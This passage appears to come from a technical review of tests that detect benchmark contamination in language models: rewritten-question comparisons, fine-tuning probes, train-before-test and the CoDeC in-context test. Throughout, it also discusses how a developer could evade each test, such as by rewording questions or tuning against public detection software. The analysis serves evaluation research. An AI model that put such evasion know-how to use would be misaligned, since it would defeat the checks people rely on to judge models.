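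The edited questions were far easier than the originals. On the MMStar benchmark, a clean LLaVA model scored 37.8% on the originals and 69.3% on the edited versions. A developer could raise the original score by 30 points and still pass, as long as the model stayed as good at the questions with edited images. The contaminated models failed because they got worse at those questions. After one pass of light fine-tuning on MMStar, LLaVA's score on the edited set fell to 44.2%. In one of the trials with reworded questions, Park and colleagues detected the contamination by a margin of only about one point. A developer who trained more carefully would probably have passed.

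Writing new questions that properly match the old ones takes a lot of work. In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) wrote new questions for one category of TruthfulQA without help from language models. They required that neither people nor a trained classifier could tell the new questions from the old, and that the two sets were about equally varied in meaning. They also checked the difficulty with models that predate TruthfulQA and so could not have trained on it. Some of the 20 newer models they tested scored as much as 16 points lower on the new questions.

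Even this check on difficulty was imprecise, with a margin of error of seven or eight points for two of the three old models. The old models were also much weaker than the ones under suspicion, so question sets that were equally hard for them may not be equally hard for the stronger models.

Rewriting the old questions automatically is much cheaper. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested 20 ways of doing so on ten models and five benchmarks. They measured two things:

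- Fidelity is the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewriting.
- Resistance is the share of rewritten questions on which a model gets the same result before and after training on the original benchmark.

No method did well on both fidelity and resistance. Replacing words with synonyms in MMLU gave a fidelity of 94% but a resistance of 89%, barely above the 88% for unchanged questions. Writing new questions about related facts raised resistance to 97% but lowered fidelity to 66%. One method turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the stored answer wrong.

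Low fidelity doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison of total scores, because the questions a model newly gets wrong may be offset by as many that it newly gets right. But an accused developer can use low fidelity to dispute the result. Light rewriting, by contrast, lets a contaminated model keep most of its advantage, as the CleanEval results showed.

### When practice on one kind of question counts as cheating

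Even a perfect set of new questions would not settle the disagreement about what a benchmark score should measure. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of MuSR, a murder-mystery benchmark, with worked solutions from a stronger model. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on that half and to 87.3% on the other half. Comparing its scores on MuSR and on new questions in the same style would show almost no gap, even though the model had trained on half of the test and its score had risen by more than 20 points.

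This doesn't happen with every benchmark. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, training on exact copies of half the tasks raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and by 2 points on the rest, a gap that a score comparison could easily detect.

The MuSR model is clean by Lan and colleagues' argument, because it really did get better at MuSR. ConStat could still count it as contaminated if the reference were a different benchmark, although Dekoninck and colleagues consider this kind of contamination by far the least severe. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses "benchmaxxing" for optimising a model towards a benchmark without using the test questions, and "benchleaking" for training on the questions themselves. The MuSR result means that a developer can benchleak and appear no more contaminated on a score-comparison test than one who benchmaxxed.

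Narrow practice is also hard to measure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results for two recent coding agents on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions with changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have overfitted the original tasks, as the paper suggests, but the modified tasks could also be harder, which would fit with the two drops differing by only 2.5 points. Correcting for difficulty with results from many other models, as ConStat does, would help separate the two explanations.

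Passing this kind of test requires real ability only in a limited sense. If the new questions are secret and well matched to the old ones, a model that does equally well on both can answer that type of question. It may still have trained on the test, and it may rank above a better model that never practised the format. To find out which model is better after equal preparation, a tester would have to fine-tune both on the same practice material before comparing them.

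## Tests that fine-tune the suspected model

Testers can use fine-tuning to deal with contamination in two ways. They can train a model further and look for signs of contamination in how it responds to the extra training. Or they can fine-tune every model on the same practice material before grading, which reduces the advantage of earlier practice but doesn't show which models had it.

The detection tests rely on the fact that a training step changes a model less when the model already predicts the text well. If a model has trained on the duck egg problem, further training on that problem or similar ones should change it less than training on a new problem would.

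Researchers built the three detection tests below to find pretraining data, and measured their accuracy mainly on Wikipedia articles, books and scientific papers. None of the three papers reports a trial against reworded data, later reinforcement learning or a developer who knows the test, so we can only infer how well the tests would withstand evasion from how they work.

### How far a score moves

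Hengxiang Zhang, Songxin Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a test called Fine-tuned Score Deviation. The tester collects a small set of texts that resemble the suspected text and are certainly new to the model, such as articles that appeared after its release. The tester fine-tunes the model on these new texts, but not on the suspected one, and compares the suspected text's score before and after:

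deviation(x) = S(x; original model) − S(x; fine-tuned model)

S can be perplexity or a similar score. In the experiments, fine-tuning lowered the perplexity of other new texts of the same kind but hardly changed that of texts the model had already trained on, so a small change in S suggests that the model had trained on the text.

In an invented example, a tester suspects a maths benchmark and fine-tunes the model on 100 newly written problems.

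| Question | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training data verbatim | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| New, with predictable wording | 5.0 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| New, with unusual wording | 9.0 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| In the training data, reworded | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.2 |

Under a plain perplexity test, the predictable new question would look the most suspicious. A tester who instead looks for deviations below 0.5 would flag only the verbatim question. The reworded question passes because the model still hasn't seen the benchmark's exact wording.

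On old and new Wikipedia articles, the method raised the AUROC of perplexity for LLaMA 7B from 64% to 92%, and the true positive rate at 5% false positives from 9% to 41%. About 100 new texts were enough for most of the improvement.

The difference in date between members and non-members matters even more here than for plain perplexity. All the non-members were articles about 2023, and so were the texts used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on these texts makes the model assign a higher probability to mentions of 2023, which lowers the perplexity of the non-members for a reason unrelated to membership. When Hengxiang Zhang and colleagues deleted the dates, the AUROC fell from 92% to 76%, and when they changed every year to 2023, it fell to 71%. They take these results as evidence that the method works without a difference between the groups, but the two groups of articles still mentioned different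 people and events.

The results on the Pile are a better guide, because members and non-members came from the same sources. Averaged over 20 parts of the Pile, the AUROC rose from 50% to 63%. It reached 89% on one collection of books but stayed near 50% on scientific papers and maths. A few results are hard to interpret. On chat logs about the Ubuntu operating system, for example, plain perplexity had an AUROC of 28%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the samples were very small or badly matched.

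The new texts also have to be of the same kind as the texts being tested. When Hengxiang Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and tested on scientific papers, the AUROC of perplexity fell from 68% to 52%. A tester who suspects a benchmark therefore needs new questions that closely resemble the old ones, as in a score-comparison test. Keeping some of the new questions out of the fine-tuning would let the tester measure how far the scores of known non-members shift and set a threshold accordingly. In the paper, the threshold came from texts whose membership was already known.

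Besides rewording the benchmark, an adaptive developer could train the model on so many similar questions that the tester's fine-tuning would barely change its results on either the benchmark questions or the new ones. Reinforcement learning might have the same effect, since it brought the loss on unseen questions close to the loss on seen ones in experiments by Wang and colleagues.

### How a benchmark's items shift relative to each other

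Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, fine-tune the model on the suspected benchmark itself. Their test, the Kernel Divergence Score, uses the model's embeddings, its numerical representations of the items. Before fine-tuning, the tester computes the similarity of every pair of items i and j:

Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

Here zᵢ and zⱼ are the embeddings, and γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. After fine-tuning, the tester computes the similarities again, as Φ′, and adds up the changes:

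score = −(1/E) · Σ |Φᵢⱼ · log(Φᵢⱼ / Φ′ᵢⱼ)|, summed over all pairs

E is the square root of the sum of all the original similarities. The score is negative. A score closer to zero means the items moved less, so the benchmark should be more contaminated.

Suppose γ is 1 and the squared distance between two new questions grows from 0.5 to 0.9 during fine-tuning. Their original similarity is 0.61, so the pair adds 0.61 × 0.4, or 0.24, to the sum. If the model was already trained on both questions and the squared distance grows only to 0.55, the pair adds 0.03. Multiplying by the original similarity gives more weight to pairs that started close together.

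To evaluate the score, Choi and colleagues mixed texts a model had seen with texts it had not, varied the share of seen texts from 0% to 100%, and checked whether the score rose with that share. The rank correlation averaged 0.99 across three datasets, where 1 means the score always rose. Using only similarities from before fine-tuning lowered the correlation to 0.68 on the Wikipedia dataset.

The 0.99 is less impressive because plain perplexity, averaged over the texts, reached 0.97 in the same trial. The zlib score reached −1.00 on book excerpts, so it tracked contamination perfectly but in the wrong direction. Averaging over hundreds of texts turns any systematic difference between two groups into a near-perfect correlation, even if the difference is unrelated to training. In all three datasets, the two groups have the usual differences in date.

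Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the trial on six parts of the Pile, with members and non-members from the same sources, and found an average correlation of 0.94. A chance difference between two samples could also produce a steady trend, but in the wrong direction about half the time, and all six trends went in the right direction. The method probably detects a real property of the dataset as a whole, even where tests on single texts are close to guessing.

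Its scores are hard to use on a model with an unknown history. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing scores between models, and recommend using the method to rank benchmarks by how contaminated they are for a single model. They did this for 13 models and 11 benchmarks. The table gives each benchmark's average rank, where 1 is the most contaminated, and its number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Average rank |
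|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 3.5 |
| MMLU, high-school psychology | 544 | 2.7 |
| MMLU, professional psychology | 798 | 4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 4.8 |
| MMLU, professional law | 1,101 | 5.1 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 6.5 |
| PIQA | 3,084 | 8.4 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 8.9 |
| MNLI | 9,815 | 9.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 10.0 |

The ranking follows the size of the benchmarks almost exactly, so it is probably weak evidence about contamination. A larger benchmark has more pairs to add up, and one pass over it takes more training steps, which move the embeddings further. The controlled trials avoided this problem by keeping the number of texts fixed within each dataset. A tester could draw samples of equal size, but would still need a clean set of similar questions to know what score to expect.

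Without such a set, the test has no threshold for a developer's model to fail. If a set is available, it is still unclear whether training on reworded questions would evade the test. Embeddings depend on meaning as well as wording, so a model that learned a reworded question might already represent the original much as it would after fine-tuning. In that case the test would detect contamination that perplexity misses. Heavy training on similar questions could defeat the test, though, by making the embeddings of clean and contaminated questions equally stable during fine-tuning.

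### Reading the updates themselves

The gradient-deviation method in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* computes what a training step would change but doesn't carry it out. The tester adds a small set of extra weights to the model, runs one text through it and calculates the gradient, which specifies how strongly and in which direction training on that text would push each weight. Eight numbers summarise each matrix of gradients. Two measure the size of the push, two measure where in the matrix the largest entries are, and four measure how concentrated or uneven the push is. One of the four is

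top-tenth share = sum of the largest 10% of |Gᵢⱼ| / sum of all |Gᵢⱼ|

where Gᵢⱼ is a single entry of the matrix. Familiar texts tend to produce small pushes concentrated on few weights. In an invented matrix of ten entries, a familiar text might give one entry of 0.5 and nine of 0.05, with a mean of 0.095 and a top-tenth share of 53%. A new text might give one entry of 1 and nine of 0.5, with a mean of 0.55 and a share of 18%.

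A small classifier then learns from labelled examples which patterns belong to members. On the Wikipedia articles, it reached an AUROC of 96% for LLaMA 7B, compared with 92% for Fine-tuned Score Deviation. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 84% of members, compared with 41%. Removing the years lowered the AUROCs to 84% and 76%, respectively.

A classifier can learn any difference between two groups, including differences unrelated to the suspected model's training. On one set of generated maths problems, the gradient method reached 95% for LLaMA 7B, while plain perplexity had an AUROC of 31%. Well-matched groups should not give a result so far below 50%, so the classifier may have learned some other difference between them. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the gradient method reached between 63% and 65% on five models, no better overall than Min-K%.

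The classifier also transfers badly between types of text. When trained on scientific papers, it reached only 66% on Wikipedia articles, and when trained on Wikipedia articles, it reached 68% on scientific papers. One reason may be that it relies partly on how far the largest gradients lie from the centre of a weight matrix. The order of the rows and columns is mostly arbitrary, so this distance has no obvious general meaning.

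The need for labelled members is a bigger obstacle for an outside tester, who would not need the test if they already knew which questions the model had trained on. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* proposes a workaround in which the tester first runs Min-K%++, then trains the classifier using its clearest results as labels. With 310 texts labelled this way, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B was 86%, compared with 82% for Min-K%++ alone. But a developer who has evaded Min-K%++ has also corrupted these labels.

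Rewording would probably also make gradients weaker evidence of contamination. During training, the size of the gradient on the correct next token's output score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a rare word in a benchmark question has a probability of 0.02 before any contamination, 0.5 after training on the exact text and 0.03 after training on a reworded copy. The values of 1 − p are then 0.98, 0.5 and 0.97, so at that word the gradient for the model trained on the reworded copy is almost the same as for a clean model.

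### Giving every model the same practice

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) fine-tune every model on the same practice material before comparing scores, instead of relying on detection. This procedure, later called train-before-test, is their remedy for "training on the test task", which covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark to shape training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider this legitimate, unlike training on the test questions, and assume that nobody can effectively detect, forbid or discourage it.

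They tried it on 56 models without chat training, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. To compare newer and older models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θ · N + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, cₑ is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are, on average, than older ones pretrained with the same computing power.

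The lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or on about 600,000 maths problems. On both benchmarks the lead shrank to half a point, too little to distinguish from zero. Qwen 1.5 also no longer looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia for the computing power used to train it.

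The researchers argue that practice explains the lead better than memorised questions do. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had almost no lead under the usual scoring, which picks the answer text that the model finds most probable. When the researchers presented the same questions as a choice between lettered options, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Memorising the answer texts should have helped in both formats. However, a model that had memorised only the letters could show the same pattern.

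The study's closest simulation of a developer preparing for a benchmark was to fine-tune some of the older models with a single pass over the training material. These models then scored 9 points higher than the untouched ones on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. After all the models had received the full fine-tuning, the lead was again about half a point.

That was a favourable case because the early and later practice used the same material, which was not the benchmark's test questions. Practice on other maths problems teaches rival models the format and methods, but not that the answer to the duck egg problem is 18. After Dekoninck and colleagues trained Llama on half of each benchmark verbatim, it scored about 30 points higher on that half than on the other. Equal practice could help rival models match Llama's score on the unseen half, but much of the 30-point difference would probably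 remain unless the practice made Llama forget the answers. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, four rounds of fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the contamination.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not report testing their method on models trained on the test questions themselves, whether verbatim or reworded, or on such models after reinforcement learning. The method might work better on models trained on reworded questions than on those trained on verbatim ones, since about half of the gain in the earlier experiments also appeared on unseen questions. The method should also help with cases like the MuSR murder mysteries, which a score comparison would have missed.

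### The effect on rankings

Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the procedure to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, using each benchmark's own training questions as practice. They measured how well two benchmarks agree about the order of the models with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

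Without practice, τ averaged 0.52, which means two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order. With practice, it averaged 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of 276 benchmark pairs. For GSM8K and MathQA, which both test maths, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

Benchmarks can agree on a wrong ranking, for example if fine-tuning erases real differences between models. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues checked for this with text from 2025, which was too recent for any of the models to have trained on. For models without chat training, perplexity on this text before fine-tuning predicted the rankings after fine-tuning well, with a τ of 0.78. Fine-tuning therefore seems to reveal existing differences between the models. For chat models, τ was only 0.51, probably because chat training raises perplexity on ordinary text while improving benchmark scores.

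More consistent rankings could also make some cheating easier to notice. A model that had memorised the answers to one benchmark might still rank far higher on it than on the other 23 after equal practice. A developer could avoid standing out by contaminating many benchmarks at once. The study included no deliberately contaminated models, so it did not measure either effect.

Giving every model equal practice also changes what the score measures. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a model's potential after adaptation, and recommend keeping ordinary scores for judging how a model performs as released. A buyer who wants to use the model unchanged still has to rely on the ordinary score, which a developer can inflate.

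### Access, cost and choice of settings

Fine-tuning tests need more access than almost any other test of a finished model. The Kernel Divergence Score and the gradient method require a model's internal values, so they work only on open models or with the developer's cooperation. Fine-tuned Score Deviation needs only fine-tuning and output probabilities, and its inventors note that some commercial services, including the one for GPT-4o, offer both. But the developer runs the service and can see the tester's data. A dishonest developer could fine-tune a clean model in place of the contaminated one, and the tester would struggle to notice.

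These tests need little computation for small models. Choi and colleagues took 39 seconds on one data-centre chip to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters on 700 texts, and about nine minutes for 4,000 longer texts. In one comparison on a single text, perplexity took 0.07 seconds, Fine-tuned Score Deviation took 0.76 seconds and the gradient method took 1.0 second. Much larger models would need far more memory and time.

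Train-before-test takes more computation because it requires fine-tuning every model in the comparison. Guanhua Zhang and colleagues did 4,392 training runs to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models, keeping the best of three attempts for each. They argue that a tester could save some of this computation by using fewer benchmarks, since different benchmarks rank the models much more consistently after fine-tuning.

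The results also depend on settings that the tester has to choose without knowing whether the model is contaminated. For Fine-tuned Score Deviation, the AUROC on Wikipedia articles varied between 81% and 92% as the size of the training steps changed. For the Kernel Divergence Score, replacing many small updates with one large one lowered the correlation from 0.999 to 0.91. Even the direction of a result can change. When Choi and colleagues averaged Fine-tuned Score Deviation over a set of book excerpts, the correlation with contamination was −0.78, while *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, which used different models and settings, reports AUROCs of 97% and 98% for the same test on the same collection of books. An accused developer could fairly object that the tester chose the settings that gave a positive result, unless the tester had fixed them in advance.

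Many newer benchmarks also lack the training questions that train-before-test normally uses. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that does without them. Each model is trained on one randomly chosen benchmark question, then trained with reinforcement learning on the remaining questions, which are also used to grade it. The paper reports that the model rankings on GSM8K and MathQA again matched much more closely, and that results on a reasoning benchmark were more stable than with ordinary fine-tuning. This version still requires the ability to train the model, so for a closed model without a fine-tuning service, the nearest substitute is to put example questions in the prompt.

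## Tests that add benchmark examples to the prompt

A tester who can't fine-tune a model can instead add an extra benchmark question to its prompt. Language models pick up a format or style from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) describes a contamination test based on this ability, named CoDeC for "contamination detection via context". The researchers developed the test at the chip company NVIDIA and first published it in October 2025.

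CoDeC measures how often adding another benchmark question to the prompt makes a model worse at predicting benchmark text. If the model is new to the benchmark, the added question gives it useful hints about the others, such as their usual length, vocabulary and style. A model that trained on the benchmark already has this information, and the added question may disrupt its recall of wording it memorised.

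### How CoDeC computes its score

The tester first computes the model's average log probability per token on a question x by itself. Then the tester puts another question from the same benchmark in front of x, computes the average for x again, and takes the difference:

Δ(x) = average log p(x after another question) − average log p(x alone)

Zawalski and colleagues skip the first ten tokens of x, where the switch from one text to another affects the probabilities. They also average Δ over five random choices of the other question. The score is the share of questions for which the extra question hurt:

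CoDeC score = number of questions with Δ(x) below 0 / number of all questions

In an invented example, a clean model averages −1.39 per token on the duck egg problem alone and −1.20 after another GSM8K problem. Δ is +0.19, so the extra problem helped. A model trained on the duck egg problem averages −0.22 alone and −0.30 after the other problem. Δ is −0.08, so the problem counts towards the score. Only the sign of Δ matters, so a drop of 0.8 would count the same.

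Suppose the tester does this for 100 questions and the log probability falls for 85 of them. The score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, a score below 60% as no evidence, and anything in between as ambiguous. The margin of error is the same as for an opinion poll:

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) = 0.07

The 95% range is therefore 78% to 92%, so the tester can't be sure the true figure is above 80%. With 1,000 questions the margin shrinks to about 2 points.

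CoDeC takes little compute because the model only has to process each question twice. In an audit of three methods by Zarzecki and colleagues, it took about three and a half minutes per run on average, compared with 12 minutes for LLM Dataset Inference and 76 for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. But CoDeC needs grey-box access, including the probabilities the model assigns to text it did not generate.

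### Trials on known training data

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with public training data, ranging from 410 million to 56 billion parameters. For each model, they scored collections of text from its training data and collections that appeared later, including recent benchmarks, news articles, newly digitised books and a log file from one of their own computers. CoDeC's AUROC for ranking whole collections, rather than single texts, was 99.9%, compared with 90% for the zlib score, 79% for Min-K% and 76% for plain loss.

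The training collections and the new ones again differed in kind as well as date. The training collections were mostly large and varied, such as Wikipedia and web pages, while several of the new ones had a very uniform format. Seeing one line of a log file helps any model predict another, so a log file gets a low score whatever its date. Zawalski and colleagues checked for this by including some uniform training collections, such as software licences, and found that variety alone could not explain the scores.

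The CoDeC fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including one from the Qwen3 family, on ten collections, five of which were new. The CoDeC score on the fine-tuning collection rose above 90% every time. Because the text was the same before and after, differences in date or style can't explain the rise.

They also checked how closely adding examples to the prompt imitates fine-tuning. They compared putting up to four examples in the prompt with fine-tuning the model for up to 60 steps. Both raised the model's confidence on GSM8K, which was new to it, and at first lowered its confidence on text from the Pile, which it had trained on. At one of the five training step sizes they tried, the confidence curves for the two methods nearly overlapped. This supports using prompt examples as a substitute that takes less compute, but the comparison covers only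 two datasets and the close match depends on the step size.

The effect was much smaller for released models whose training data is secret. Zawalski and colleagues scored six of them on problems from a yearly mathematics competition. The median score was 5 to 15 points higher for years before each model's training ended than for years after.

### A survey of released models

Zawalski and colleagues then applied CoDeC to more than 40 released models and found that most scores were well below 80%. The only two scores above 80% on official test questions were 84% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus on AIME 2024 and 82% for Devstral-Small on AIME 2025.

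AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so the margin of error for Devstral-Small is about 14 points either way. Llama-3.1-8B scored 62% on the same questions, although Meta released it months before the competition. A model can therefore score in the ambiguous range even when it could not have trained on the benchmark.

Zawalski and colleagues recommend using fixed thresholds and also comparing models on the same benchmark, which gives clearer results. On HellaSwag's test questions, three models from Microsoft's Phi-4 family scored between 64% and 72%, while no other model scored above 13%. The Phi-4 models' training made them unusually familiar with this type of text, perhaps because it included the test questions, the benchmark's official training questions or synthetic text that resembles them.

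The survey has since grown to more than 60 models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, Zawalski and colleagues report contamination scores of 88% for Llama-4-Scout, 87% for MiniMax-M2.7 and 84% for GLM-4.6. But Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model released before the exam, also scores 68%. A question about one field does little to help a model predict a question about another, so a benchmark this varied produces high scores even for clean models. Zawalski and colleagues now treat scores from 40% to 80% as ambiguous.

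### High scores from related data

Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score does not prove that a model trained on the benchmark. When they fine-tuned a Pythia model on part of MMLU, its score also became high on the MMLU questions they had left out, and it rose slightly on other question-and-answer benchmarks. Some collections that no model had trained on reached 60%, including product reviews and news articles, which resemble text that is common on the web.

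Zarzecki and colleagues tested how CoDeC performs when the training text and the unseen text match. They scored four sizes of Pythia on four parts of the Pile, using both text the models had trained on and text the Pile's creators had held back. CoDeC flagged both kinds of text in every case, so all 16 results on held-back text were false positives. For web pages, the scores were 86% to 88% on the training text and 84% to 86% on the held-back text.

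Across the whole audit, CoDeC gave the right result in 71 of 144 cases, compared with 105 of 144 for LLM Dataset Inference. Ambiguous scores are counted as failures here, and CoDeC was not designed for this task, since Zawalski and colleagues do not claim that it identifies the exact questions used in training. But a tester needs to identify them when a developer has trained on a benchmark's official training questions, which most people consider legitimate, and may also have trained on its test questions. A dishonest developer could disclose only the training on official training questions and use it to explain any score.

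The results for the Qwen2.5 models suggest that CoDeC can sometimes tell the difference. According to Zawalski and colleagues, Qwen's technical report states that the developers trained on GSM8K's official training questions and removed those that overlapped heavily with the test questions. The table gives the CoDeC scores.

| Model | GSM8K training questions | GSM8K test questions |
|---|---|---|
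| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45% | 11% |

Zawalski and colleagues regard the gap as independent confirmation that the removal worked. But their own MMLU experiment suggests that training on some of a benchmark's questions should also raise the score on the rest, and here it hardly did. Zarzecki and colleagues got a different pattern with OLMo 2, whose developers also trained on the GSM8K training questions and kept the test questions out. For the 7B version, CoDeC flagged the test questions but not the training questions.

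The amount of repetition in training may explain why the results differ so much, but neither team tested this. A low score on the test questions combined with a high score on the training questions, as with Qwen2.5, is still mildly reassuring. High scores on both could come from either kind of training.

### Training on altered questions

Because CoDeC responds to familiarity with a benchmark's general style, it may be harder to evade by rewording than tests that depend on exact text. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on altered versions of MMLU and measured its CoDeC score on the original. Some versions kept only a quarter of each item, and others had random letters added or different spacing and capitals. The score still became high, and they conclude that simple alterations of the data cannot evade the test.

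In a further experiment, Zawalski and colleagues used a GPT model to reword MMLU, GSM8K and two other datasets. They trained Pythia on the reworded versions and scored it on the originals, then did the reverse. They say the contamination was clearly detected in both cases, but they show the results only as curves, without exact figures.

This is promising because the perplexity-based tests that Dekoninck and colleagues tried failed on reworded text. CoDeC has an easier task because it produces one result for a whole benchmark, but that is usually what a tester needs.

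Zawalski and colleagues recorded how CoDeC scores changed but did not report whether the training made the model better at answering the questions. A developer trying to evade detection wants the largest gain in accuracy for a given risk of being caught, and that trade-off is still unmeasured. A small amount of training might raise accuracy before CoDeC detects it, or CoDeC might detect the training long before accuracy improves.

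The training in these experiments was also simple. In one run, Zawalski and colleagues mixed benchmark questions with other text to imitate an ordinary training set, and again detected the contamination. But they did not then train the model with reinforcement learning, which largely hid contamination from loss tests in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

Another untested case is fine-tuning that teaches a model only to produce the answer and leaves it with little memory of the question. Zawalski and colleagues advise testers to score only the question text, because testers can be more confident that it appeared in training in that form. Scoring the answers instead may not help, since several models in the survey scored high on the problem statements of MATH-500 but none scored above 45% on the solutions.

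### Settings that change the score

The advice to use only the question text exists because adding labels such as "Question:" or changing the spacing lowers the CoDeC score, even for text the model trained on. The extra example then teaches the model the label, which makes the second question easier to predict. A tester who runs the benchmark in its usual format could therefore miss contamination that the question text alone would have revealed.

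The choice of the extra example matters even more. Zawalski and colleagues normally choose it at random, but when they chose the most similar text from the same collection, the score on training data from the Pile fell from 84% to 53%, and the score on MMLU, which was new to the model, fell from 37% to below 1%. The gap between the two datasets' scores hardly changed, but a tester using the 60% threshold would have judged both uncontaminated. The thresholds therefore apply only when the extra example is chosen at random.

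A benchmark's own content can also distort the result. If a collection consists of one text repeated many times, the extra example contains the answer and every model scores 0%. Mixing several unrelated collections raises the score instead. Four models that each scored below 20% on the separate parts scored between 37% and 57% on the mixture. Zawalski and colleagues argue that developers can't exploit these effects because the tester chooses the benchmark. That is correct for existing benchmarks, and ordinary ones are far too varied for repetition to distort the score. In their trial, a collection with only eight different texts, each repeated 16 times, gave almost the normal score.

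### Would evading CoDeC require a better model?

Zawalski and colleagues concede that a developer might find a training method that keeps CoDeC scores low. They add that such a method would itself be a notable advance if it preserved a model's ability to learn and stopped it from absorbing patterns specific to one dataset. This resembles the argument that passing a score-comparison test requires real ability.

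The argument is sound under CoDeC's definition of contamination, which excludes a model that has not absorbed a benchmark's patterns. But a cheating developer only needs a model that can give the benchmark's answers and still get a low CoDeC score, whether or not it has absorbed those patterns. Nothing in the test's design rules out such a model.

This argument is also weaker than the corresponding one for score comparison. A model has to answer new questions correctly to pass a score-comparison test, and that is at least close to what the benchmark is meant to measure. It can pass CoDeC just by predicting the wording of enough questions slightly better after an extra example. A model that had memorized a whole benchmark could still pass if the example helped its predictions slightly more than it disrupted its recall.

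Large models already get low scores on data they trained on, without any special method. Qwen2.5-72B scored 45% on the GSM8K training questions, which counts as no evidence of contamination under the paper's thresholds. Zarzecki and colleagues found that OLMo 2's score on the same questions fell from 86% for the 1B version to 56% for the 7B and 17% for the 13B. In the survey, an NVIDIA Nemotron model with 253 billion parameters never scored above 22%, while one with 8 billion reached 76%.

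Zawalski and colleagues suggest that larger models rely less on memorisation. If this is right, these models' low contamination scores are accurate and their benchmark results mostly reflect ability. But larger models may also make better use of examples in the prompt, which would lower the contamination score even when a model has memorised the benchmark.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train models of several sizes on half of a benchmark and compare the gain in accuracy on that half with the CoDeC score. Neither team reports doing this. Until someone does, a low score is weak evidence that a large model did not train on a benchmark. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that the Gemma 3 models probably did not train on the GSM8K training questions, based on low CoDeC scores and a negative result from LLM Dataset Inference. The CoDeC scores do little to support this, because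 OLMo 2 13B scored 17% on questions it had certainly trained on.

Later training can also make scores on the test falsely high. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored above 99% on every dataset in the survey. Zawalski and colleagues traced this to heavy training for chat and reasoning, which left the model poor at continuing ordinary text. Adding an example made the model less confident even when the example was identical to the text that followed, because the model kept predicting that the passage would end and a dialogue or chain of reasoning would begin.

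These scores are not credible evidence that GPT-OSS trained on everything, so a tester has to discard them. A contaminated model that scored high on everything would also escape detection by CoDeC, because its developer could show that it scores 99% even on text written after its training.

### Use of CoDeC by others

The audit by Zarzecki and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent replication. It confirms the broad pattern, with OLMo 2's pretraining data scoring highest on average, its later training data next, and benchmarks used only for evaluation lowest. But scores for individual datasets overlapped too much to classify any one of them reliably. Zarzecki and colleagues recommend using CoDeC to compare many models on one dataset and look for outliers, rather than to certify that a benchmark is clean.

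Others have begun to rely on the test anyway. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses CoDeC to audit the datasets in its own experiments and describes a negative Δ as the sign of memorised data without discussing how related data could cause it. The documentation for NVIDIA's *codec* lists ready-made tasks for AIME, GSM8K, HellaSwag and other benchmarks.

Neither Zawalski and colleagues nor Zarzecki and colleagues tested CoDeC against a developer who adapts to evade it. Zawalski and colleagues cite earlier work on privacy-preserving fine-tuning, which aims to hide whether a text was in the training data, but they don't report testing CoDeC against it. Cropping and rewording are attacks on other tests, which depend on exact wording. A developer trying to evade CoDeC would instead target how an extra example affects the model, and could use the public software to check each version's score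 before releasing one.

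## Tests that plant marks in the benchmark before release

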